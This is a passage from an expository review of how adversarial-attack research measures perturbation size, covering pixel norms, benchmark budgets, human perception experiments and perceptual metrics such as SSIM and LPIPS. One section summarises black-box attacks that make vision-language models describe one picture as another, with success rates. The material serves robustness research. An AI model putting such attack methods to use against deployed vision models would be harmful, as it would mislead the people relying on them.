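Images in a dataset also usually have the same size, or researchers resize them to match. The 500th value in one image then corresponds to the 500th value in another, so subtracting them makes sense. In text, inserting a word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word by one place, and a position-by-position comparison finds nearly all of them changed. Tables have fixed columns, but Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that columns are not interchangeable in the way that pixels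 are. A one-unit change in age means something different from a one-unit change in income.

Almost any small change to an image gives another valid image. If each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, it has 17 possible settings (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so there are up to 17^3,072 versions of it, all of them valid. Changing the values in a table as freely can produce a negative age or a yes-or-no answer of 0.4, so Ballet and colleagues have to force the results back into permitted ranges.

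Readers can check an image attack by comparing the original and altered photographs side by side, and most people can name what is in them. Ballet and colleagues note that only an expert can judge the right answer for a loan application or spot tampering in it. Readers would learn very little from a drawing of a graph with thousands of links.

Image researchers also used the same datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and even reused individual photographs. Sen and colleagues chose pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat because earlier papers had made them popular. Research on text was scarcer and less balanced. Of the 47 papers that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, three dealt with testing and verification, one specialised in defence, and the rest were about attacks.

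The last advantage is that the norms make it easy for projected gradient descent to bring a perturbation back within the budget. For L∞, the attacker cuts any difference larger than the budget down to the budget. For L2, they shrink the whole perturbation in proportion, so if it measures 2 and the budget is 0.5, they divide every difference by 4. L1 takes a little more work because the attacker reduces the size of every difference by the same amount, stopping at zero, and has to search for the amount that just meets the budget.

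For a linear classifier the norms even give an exact proof. Suppose the model decides between two classes by whether the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b is above or below zero. With an L∞ budget of ε, the most an attacker can lower the score is

ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

so an image whose score is higher than this is safe from every permitted change. Goodfellow and colleagues put the same term into the training loss, which lets a linear model train against the worst case without searching for it. They also showed how bad the worst case can be for an ordinary linear model that separates 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25.

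Deep networks have no formula this simple. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing a network's exact robustness under an Lp budget is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Evaluation was therefore still hard with Lp norms, but easier than with the alternatives. In text, for example, ten words with five possible choices each already give 9.8 million sentences, and no simple rescaling turns a sentence that isn't permitted into the nearest one that is.

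### Convenience and habit

These advantages make norms easy to use, but they are not evidence that a norm measures what people see. For a norm to do that, there would have to be a value of p for which every picture has a threshold distance, below which an average person sees no difference and above which they do. Sen and colleagues tested this hypothesis with human observers and rejected it.

In Sen and colleagues' survey, none of the 27 papers that used pixel norms gave evidence for the choice, and half followed earlier papers. The sample is small and limited to heavily cited papers from before mid-2019, so it may not represent the whole field, but heavily cited papers are the ones that others copy. The published version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, adds that many researchers readily admit choosing norms for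 mathematical convenience.

Benchmarks have reinforced the habit. RobustBench explains that it began with L∞ and L2 because they were the most studied settings. To show why Lp robustness is still interesting, it lists applications such as security, interpretability and transfer learning (reusing a trained model for a new task), but the list doesn't include a match with human vision. This seems a fair defence of the norms as a research tool, made without claiming that they measure similarity.

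### The standard budgets

RobustBench has four Lp tracks. The table's counts and average scores for adversarially trained models are Bunzel's, from July 2026. The best scores come from the downloadable collection that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain for *RobustBench*. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best in the collection |
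|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 59.68% |

L∞ accounts for 166 of the 186 models. The top score on the first track depends on the attack used to measure it. Bunzel reports 75.28% for a model that the collection lists at 73.10%. A stronger attack probably explains the lower number, since RobustBench aims to publish the best known estimate for each model, including results from attacks outside its standard set.

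Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets allows some changes that the other rules out. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Concentrated on one black pixel, it turns the pixel dark grey, at about 74 out of 255, which exceeds the L∞ limit of 8 steps. The white dot and the faint change in the worked example both have L2 distances above 1.7, so neither fits within the L2 budget.

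L2 budgets also don't carry over between image sizes. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of 6.1. That is three and a half times the distance from changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, although each value changes only half as much.

None of these tracks uses L1, and budgets for it vary. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness tests, tries L1 budgets from 1 to 10 and several for L2 and L∞, on the grounds that testing with only one norm can miss a model's worst failures.

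A good score within an L∞ budget is a poor guide to accuracy under some changes outside it. In a small test by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures under heavy simulated fog, an ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three networks adversarially trained under L∞ labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the kinds of corruption in that dataset.

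### The same L1 distance, spread differently

The worked example paired a faint change with a white dot at the same L2 distance. Distance limits in real attacks are similarly ambiguous. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited attacks on CIFAR-10 to an L1 distance of 4. An attacker could reach that limit by changing four values from 0 to 1, which is slightly more than turning one black pixel white. Spreading the same total evenly over all 3,072 values would change each by about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

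L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes in a few values, as the example with three gradients suggests. To test whether this concentration is necessary, Shirian and colleagues kept the L1 budget and capped how far any single value could move. They tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 with three attacks on six models without adversarial training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and model, they picked the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

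A cap of 32/255 or less was enough every time. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%. The effective number of changed values, which Shirian and colleagues calculate as L1² / L2², nearly tripled. This number equals k when an attacker spreads a change evenly over k values. In the worked example, it is 3,072 for the faint change and 3 for the white dot.

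To rule out the possibility that the capped attacks had simply used less of their budget, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same picture with that size as its budget. For one attack on an ImageNet model, the median largest change was 117 steps on the 0-to-255 scale without the cap and 4 steps with it. The effective number of changed values was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. The L1 distance alone would not show this difference. The capped changes on ImageNet were smaller according to learned measures of image similarity, but Shirian and colleagues don't claim that people would fail to notice them.

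The attack has to work within the cap from the start. Trimming finished perturbations to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 gave one attack a success rate of 47%, compared with 92% when it searched under the cap. For another attack, the rates were 4% and 92%. Trimming discards part of the perturbation, whereas a search under the cap can move that part to other pixels.

A weakness of the 97% figure is that the uncapped attacks did not always perform as well as they could have. Every perturbation allowed under a cap is also allowed without one, so a perfect attacker could never gain from a cap. Yet on one ImageNet model, an attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped search must have missed many solutions, and using it as the baseline makes the capped attacks look better than they are.

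Results were mixed for adversarially trained models. On an ImageNet model trained against L∞ changes, one attack did not reach the 95% mark under any cap, while another lost none of its success with a cap of 4/255.

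## Whether pixel distances match what people see

Only experiments with people can show whether a small pixel distance means two pictures look alike. Sharif and colleagues tested the three usual norms on 399 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person saw 25 small pictures, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

For each norm, one group saw the original images. A second saw ordinary adversarial examples, which were made to fool a network but not people. A third saw misleading images, which were about as close to the originals but were made to fool both networks and people. The networks came from Mądry's research group and were among the hardest to attack at the time.

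The L0 test used 75 handwritten digits. A standard attack fooled the network on 68 of them and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. A member of the team made the misleading versions by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's output along the way, and changed 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784. The L2 and L∞ tests used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs each, and a program made both the ordinary and the misleading examples. At the same pixel distance, it steered the ordinary ones towards a high score on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of two pictures, and the misleading ones towards a low score.

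The table gives the share of answers that matched the original's correct label.

| Limit | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The hand-edited digits give the clearest result. By majority answer, none of them kept its original label. People were confident that they saw a different digit, rating their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, not far below the 4.47 for unaltered digits. Confidence in the misleading photographs fell to about 3, which suggests that many had become hard to recognise rather than turned into something else. In all three tests, images at about the same distance from their originals got very different answers, so a small distance doesn't guarantee similarity.

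Slightly rotating or shifting an image can produce a large pixel distance even though the image looks much the same. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 photographs, of a dog and a horse, that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, and the largest single change was at least 0.87. The pictures still plainly show a dog and a horse, although a network labelled them "cat" and "truck".

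These results show that no single L2 limit for such photographs can admit the harmless rotations and exclude the pictures that people often mislabelled. The limit must be about 16 to admit the rotations, but the mislabelled pictures are at a distance of only 6.

### Were the budgets too large?

An L∞ budget of 0.1 is 25.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, over three times the 8/255 now standard for CIFAR-10. The L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the current standard of 0.5 and, if spread evenly, changes every color value in the image by about 28 steps.

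Sharif and colleagues took the limit of 0.1 from Goodfellow's earlier experiments. They found no accepted upper limit for L2, so they chose 6 because people still recognised ordinary adversarial examples at that distance. They concede that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. The two photograph tests therefore provide little evidence about whether people would still see the original label at the lower limits used today. The L0 result is harder to dismiss because published attacks had changed a similar share of pixels.

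Lowering the budget doesn't make the norms good measures of similarity, though, because it excludes even more harmless changes. Sharif and colleagues add that there may then be no adversarial examples within the budget.

### Measuring where people start to notice

Sen and colleagues tested visibility directly, rather than through labels. The 42 participants they retained adjusted changes to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat until each picture first looked different from the original. Each photograph was 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 values, and participants adjusted it in ten directions:

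- two changed a single red value
- four changed 288 values, as scattered dots, around the animal's eyes or in a small rectangle
- one changed a square of 101 by 101 pixels
- one changed every value
- two followed the perturbations that the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent had found against Inception V3, an image classifier.

In the eight hand-made directions, each key press moved the chosen values one step, up if they were dark and down if they were bright.

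Write v for a direction and a for the strength of the change at the just noticeable difference. The picture at that point is x + av, and its distance from the original is D(x, x + av). Suppose that D matches human vision perfectly. All ten of these pictures are just noticeably different from x, so D must put them all at the same distance. The researchers therefore divide the largest of these distances by the smallest:

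κ(D) = largest D(x, x + av) ÷ smallest D(x, x + av)

The condition number κ (kappa) is 1 for a perfect measure and rises as the measure departs from human judgment. The formula doesn't include ε, so a badly chosen budget can't explain a bad result. Testing ten directions can underestimate κ but not overestimate it, because an untested direction might give a larger or smaller distance than any of the ten.

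In the macaw photograph, people noticed an even loss of contrast at a median L2 distance of 4,402, measured on the 0-to-255 scale, and the projected gradient descent perturbation at 1,049. Dividing by √268,203, about 518, gives a typical change per value of 8.5 steps for the contrast loss and 2 for the attack. People noticed the attack's irregular pattern at about a quarter of the distance needed for the contrast loss, so these two directions alone put κ at 4.2 or more.

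The table gives κ over all ten directions. L3 is the general norm formula with p = 3. The SSIM row uses 1 − SSIM, because identical pictures have an SSIM of 1. The last row compares the 2,048 numbers that Inception V3 computes just before it chooses a label.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
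| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features, L2 distance | 512 | 683 | 381 |

(The paper prints 499,559 for the macaw's L1 value. This must be a misprint, because the L1 value is 518 times the L2 value for the other two pictures, and 518 × 95.7 is about 49,560.)

None of the measures has a κ close to 1, but the largest κs are due in large part to the two directions that change a single value. Judging from the macaw figures, people who noticed the altered red value did so at about 46 steps. That is an L1 distance of 46, while changing all 268,203 values by 8.5 steps gives an L1 distance of about 2.28 million. Most of that ratio comes from the number of pixels. With the same two thresholds, a picture with four times as many pixels would have an L1 κ four times as large. The number of values contributes a factor of 268,203 to κ for L1, but only 518 for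 L2 and 64 for L3.

A similar effect probably inflates the values in the SSIM row. Sen and colleagues averaged SSIM over windows of 7 by 7 pixels. One altered value falls in only 49 of about 86,000 windows, so the average hardly changes even when a person can see the dot.

In the two single-value directions, participants gave up without seeing the change about half the time (50.8% and 51.6%), after reaching the maximum of 128 steps. The table leaves those answers out, so it describes only the people who noticed. The researchers also repeated the calculation, counting the missing answers as infinitely large and using the first quartile instead of the median. The macaw's L3 value then fell from 11.9 to 5.7, while its SSIM value rose from 56,933 to 255,502. Because the values change this much, the table is a poor guide to which measure is best.

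The mismatch remains without the single-value directions. The L2 figure for the macaw is still at least 4.2. For network features it is at least 7.6, since people noticed 288 scattered red values at a distance of 1.8 and the projected gradient descent attack at 13.6. That comparison puts network features at a disadvantage, because the attack was built to disturb the network that supplied them.

In two cases, an L∞ limit of 8/255 doesn't match what people notice. When the colours in a small rectangle of the cat photograph changed, people didn't notice until 35 steps, but Inception V3 labelled the picture "lynx" from 20 steps on. The limit therefore excludes an attack that fools the model before people notice the change. In the panda photograph, people noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation at 4 steps, so the limit allows versions that an attentive person would notice.

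Three photographs are a small sample. Participants could also go back to the original at any time, which probably helped them notice changes they would have missed in a single picture.

### Two detection rates at the same budget

Two recent studies asked people to mark single pictures as perturbed or clean. At a perturbation size of 8/255, people caught most of the altered pictures in one study but missed most of them in the other.

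*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (January 2025) reported the high rate, using photographs of birds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the low rate in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to make them describe one picture as if it were another.

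| | Bird photographs, 2025 | Attacks on vision-language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 330 people | 10 groups |
| Pictures per participant | 50, of which 40 perturbed | 50, of which 25 perturbed |
| Perturbed pictures flagged at 4/255 | More than half | Not tested |
| At 8/255 | Over 80% | 27.4% |
| At 16/255 | Not tested | 42% |

The kind of perturbation explains at least part of the gap. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told participants that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. All 40 were perturbed, so the results rank the attacks by how suspicious their pictures looked but don't measure how often people detect them. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from the group's own M-Attack-V2 and 30%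 from its predecessor.

The attacks had the same budget but used different amounts of it. AnyAttack changed pixel values by about 14 steps on average, and M-Attack-V2 by about 10. The pattern of the changes must matter as well as their size, because SSA-CWA changed values by about 15 steps yet drew less suspicion than AnyAttack.

The choice of pictures may also have contributed. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) designs adversarial patches around the finding that people are less sensitive to changes in busy textures than along edges. Bird photographs often have a smooth, blurred background, with little texture to mask added grain. The 2026 study used a more general collection of pictures. Neither study tested this explanation.

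The studies also differed in instructions and practice. Before the bird study began, participants saw two example pairs, each with a clean picture beside a perturbed one, so they knew what to look for. The perturbation was 8/255 in one pair and 1/255 in the other. Participants then saw each bird in five versions. Zhao and colleagues told participants to look for perturbations but describe no such training or repetition.

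The remaining explanation is false alarms, where someone marks a clean picture as perturbed. Four out of five pictures in the bird study were perturbed, so a participant who marked every picture would have caught all the perturbed ones and been right 80% of the time. The paper plots the false alarm rate but doesn't discuss it. In the 2026 study, participants wrongly flagged 6.9% of the clean pictures in the 8/255 test and 2% in the 16/255 test.

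Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates how well people can see a difference from how readily they report one. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer an impression of oddness, that the strength of these impressions follows a bell curve, and that the viewer reports a perturbation when the impression passes a personal cut-off. Sensitivity is the gap between the average impressions from perturbed and clean pictures, measured in standard deviations. The averages in the 2026 study give a sensitivity of about 0.9 at 8/255 and 1.9 at 16/255. Sensitivity roughly doubled with the budget, but the share of perturbed pictures that people flagged rose only from 27.4% to 42% because participants in the 16/255 test were more reluctant to report a change.

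Under the same model, people with a sensitivity of 0.9 could catch 80% of perturbed pictures only if they also flagged almost half of the clean ones. If participants in the bird study flagged clean pictures much less often than that, they really did see the changes better.

People detect alterations even more often when they see the images side by side. Volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* saw each face next to its altered copy and picked out the copy 88.3% of the time at 16/255, about twice the share flagged in the 2026 study. The answer format also matters, so Fazlija and colleagues replaced the forced yes or no with a five-point scale and added attention checks.

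The bird study concludes that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful. But attacks with a smaller perturbation budget succeed less often. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 68% of the time at 16/255, 44% at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255.

### Models that ignore too much

A visible perturbation is mainly a problem for the attacker. But Sharif and colleagues warned that defenders who use too large a perturbation budget in adversarial training risk teaching the model to classify images differently from how people do.

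Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for pictures that expose this fault, which they call excessive invariance. These pictures are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. They stay within the allowed distance of the original, and the model gives them the same label as the original, but people label them differently.

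The researchers worked with handwritten digits, the only images for which anyone had trained models to resist large changes. For each test digit, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for altering the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit on pixel changes. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

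With an L0 limit, 55 of the program's 100 digits succeeded, and the successful ones differed from the originals in about 26 pixels on average. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, 21% of the program's digits and 26% of the hand-made ones succeeded. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

Defended models did worse than undefended ones on the digits whose labels had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, while a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and agreement with people fell as the budget grew.

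They also tested a certified network, whose developers had proved that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits it agreed with people 12% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, and the original label is now wrong for many of these pictures.

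Ordinary test scores don't reveal the fault, because the digits in the dataset are centred and tidy, and few look almost like a digit from another class. A model can therefore rely on shortcuts such as the number of bright pixels, which in this dataset is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 and remains useful after a change of 0.4 per pixel. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

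Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance function. A single budget works only if the function puts every picture with the original's label closer to the original than any picture with a different label, which was not the case for the rotated photographs.

They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. Researchers therefore cannot expect to have a distance function that always agrees with the correct labels before they have a perfect classifier.

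The evidence is thinner for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was invisible. They also cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and other work in which L∞ changes of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 pictures from one class towards another. Both sizes exceed the standard budgets. It is still unclear whether training at those budgets already makes models ignore changes that matter to people, though in the digit experiments even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more prone to this than undefended ones.

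### Small changes that shift people's choices

So far, a change has counted as harmless to people if they don't notice it or still label the input correctly. But some experiments have found that perturbations designed to fool neural networks can also influence people's choices.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, covered it with random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. They chose a perturbation budget of 32/255, large enough to be noticeable but small enough that a person with time to look would still see the original animal. As a control, they flipped the same perturbations upside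 down before adding them.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in errors over the upside-down noise at 4 to 9 percentage points for 38 participants. They also point out that the noise may partly have worked by covering up important details, since people who could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked still made more errors with the adversarial noise than with the control (13.5% against 8.9%).

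Their own main experiments used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. In one of them, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, each perturbed towards a different class that didn't match the photograph. For instance, they might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. In other rounds, the question was about the other class. People who merely preferred the sharper or cleaner picture would choose the same one whichever class the question was about.

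People tended to choose the picture that the networks favoured, and the tendency grew with the perturbation budget. At 2/255 they chose it in 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. If people guessed evenly whenever the perturbation had no influence, it determined their choice in about 4% of trials. A network that the attack was not built for made the corresponding choice 85.3% of the time. When people only had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

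*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives a reason for caution about such results. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between people and images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour and on the few answer choices, and it fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for these factors. The paper appeared before the 2023 study, whose paired questions address part of the criticism. Still, an effect of two percentage points is far from the complete change of label seen in networks.

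"Imperceptible" is a poor description of a change that affects people's choices, even weakly. In the bird study, people almost always missed the smallest perturbations, yet changes of 2/255 were enough to bias people's choices in the 2023 experiments. People may be influenced by a change they don't report, or see a change clearly and dismiss it as grain. Elsayed and colleagues reject defining adversarial examples as imperceptible, because that definition would exclude any change that altered what a person saw.

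## Image measures that try to model perception

The condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε works with any distance function, so one response to the failures of pixel norms is to keep the condition and look for a better D. Candidates include hand-written formulas for structure, colour or movement, and neural networks fitted to human judgments.

### Structural similarity

SSIM slides a small window over both pictures. At each position it uses the average brightness of the window in each picture (μ and μ′), the spread of values around that average (the standard deviations σ and σ′), and the covariance of the two windows, which is high when both are light and dark in the same places. It multiplies three terms:

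- luminance = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)
- contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)
- structure = (covariance + C₂/2) / (σσ′ + C₂/2)

The constants keep the denominators from being zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. The average over all windows is the SSIM of the pair, and an attacker can use 1 − SSIM as D.

In a window with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, brightening every value by 0.1 lowers SSIM's luminance term to 0.984 and leaves the other two terms at 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has about the same L2 size but lowers SSIM to 0.68. SSIM also penalizes noise less in textured areas. Noise of 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.48 on a perfectly flat patch of sky and 0.99 on a busy patch with a standard deviation of 0.2, which fits the finding that people notice grain less in busy areas.

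Sharif and colleagues show that SSIM can be high even when two images show different people. Their example is a photograph and a copy with another person's face swapped in, which have an SSIM of 0.95. Averaging over windows can hide a local change like this. If nine-tenths of the windows match exactly and the rest score 0.5, the average is also 0.95.

SSIM can also give a very low score to two images that look nearly the same. For the one-pixel shift of the fine stripes, it falls to almost −1, the lowest possible score. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) mentions a variant, complex wavelet SSIM, that is less sensitive to small movements.

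### Colour, moved brightness and warping

CIEDE2000 is an international standard formula for the difference between two colours. It first converts each colour from red, green and blue values into lightness (0 for black, 100 for white), chroma (how vivid the colour is) and hue. It then combines the three differences:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R × (ΔC/S_C) × (ΔH/S_H)]

The S terms shrink differences that people find hard to see, and R corrects a mismatch for blues. For example, S_C is 1 + 0.045 × the average chroma of the two colours. A chroma difference of 5 counts as about 4.5 between two near-greys with an average chroma of 2.5, but only about 1.1 between vivid colours with an average of 80. The smallest difference people notice between two large patches side by side is a ΔE of roughly 1.

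An attacker gets a distance between pictures by computing ΔE for each pixel and combining the results, for instance with an L2 norm. This measure handles colour better than the norms do but still compares pixels one at a time. Shifting the stripes gives a ΔE of 100 at nearly every pixel, the full difference between black and white. The formula also doesn't account for whether a small colour error is in a smooth sky, where people may see it, or in gravel, where they probably won't.

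The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as sand and asks how much work it takes to rearrange one picture into the other:

W(x, x′) = the minimum of Σ Tᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the share of the picture's total brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels, and the minimum is over all plans that turn x into x′. Moving a white dot by one pixel gives a distance of 1 and moving it by ten gives 10, whereas the L2 distance is the same for both. Shifting the stripes by one pixel also gives 1, apart from edge effects.

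The measure gives too small a distance for fine patterns, because brightness only has to move to a neighbouring pixel. If a flat grey picture with values of 0.5 becomes a checkerboard of 0.4 and 0.6, a tenth of the brightness has moved by one pixel, so the distance is 0.1. That is a tenth of the distance for the shifted stripes, though each square of the checkerboard differs from its neighbours by 51 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The basic formula also requires the two pictures to have equal total brightness. If researchers rescale them to meet this requirement, the distance between a photograph and a copy half as bright is 0.

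A warping attack moves the contents of a picture without adding new colours. Each pixel i in the adversarial image x′ takes its value from a point in the original image x that lies uᵢ pixels across and vᵢ pixels down from it. Researchers can measure the warp by its largest displacement, the maximum of √(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), or by its unevenness, the sum of √((uᵢ − uⱼ)² + (vᵢ − vⱼ)²) over neighbouring pixels i and j.

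The first measure gives the same value for moving the whole picture by one pixel as for putting a one-pixel kink in a straight door frame, although the kink is easier to spot. Unevenness separates these two cases, but it is 0 for any uniform shift, even one that moves the subject out of the picture. Neither measure applies when the attacker also changes colours.

### Comparing pictures inside a network

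Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes each picture. A common choice is AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs. Each layer produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called activations, at every position. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts the list for one picture from the list for the other, multiplies each entry by a weight, and adds up the squares:

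D(x, x′) = Σ over layers l of (1/Nₗ) × Σ over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (a − a′)‖²

Here a and a′ are the scaled lists, Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If a position has the activations (3, 4) in one picture and (4, 3) in the other, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, the squared difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second picture's activations were (6, 8) instead, the difference would be 0, because only the relative sizes of the activations count.

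The weights are learned from BAPPS, a collection of small image patches. People saw a reference patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the reference. Training adjusts the weights so that the distances from the reference to the two versions predict these choices.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) limited the LPIPS distance between the original and adversarial images, and called this the neural perceptual threat model. They left out the fitted weights and took the square root of the total, so their distances are on a different scale from those given by the formula above. If all the weights in the formula are 1, a distance of 0.25 becomes 0.5 in their version.

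An LPIPS budget is harder to enforce than a pixel norm because no simple formula finds the nearest permitted picture. One of their two attacks, Perceptual PGD, approximates each step and each return to the permitted region. The other, the Lagrangian attack, subtracts a penalty for exceeding the budget:

maximise L(F(x′), c) − λ × max(0, D(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the budget. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies outside the budget, trying five values in all. If the last result is still outside, the attack pulls it back inside.

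### Do people agree with LPIPS?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether people could see the alterations, collecting about 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs of pictures. Participants saw each picture for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and said whether the two were the same. When the pictures were identical, people called them different only 4.1% of the time. The table shows the share of altered pairs that they called different.

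| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to the frequencies in a JPEG file | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian attack (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

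The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated strongly with the share of "different" answers (r = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation). Even an untrained network with random parameters gave a better correlation than L2.

This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank kinds of attack by visibility, but weaker evidence that it can rank individual images, because averaging removes much of the variation between them. The last two rows show that an LPIPS limit doesn't determine how visible an attack will be. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed the Lagrangian attack three times as often as Perceptual PGD, perhaps partly because the two attacks used different amounts of the allowed LPIPS distance.

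### Training against an LPIPS budget

Perceptual adversarial training works like standard adversarial training but searches for the worst perturbation within an LPIPS limit. The full Lagrangian attack is too slow to run at every training step, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version that raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single search and skips the final correction. Some training images therefore exceed the limit, which is acceptable in training but would not be in a test.

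They then attacked the finished models with methods not used in training. The results below are for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of pictures that a model labelled correctly under all four of the L∞, L2, warping and recolouring attacks.

| Trained against | Unaltered pictures | L∞ attack | Average over unseen attacks | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.6% | 1.0% |
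| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 25.3% | 4.0% |
| The worst of all four each time | 84.0% | 25.7% | (none unseen) | 21.4% |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 48.5% | 27.8% |

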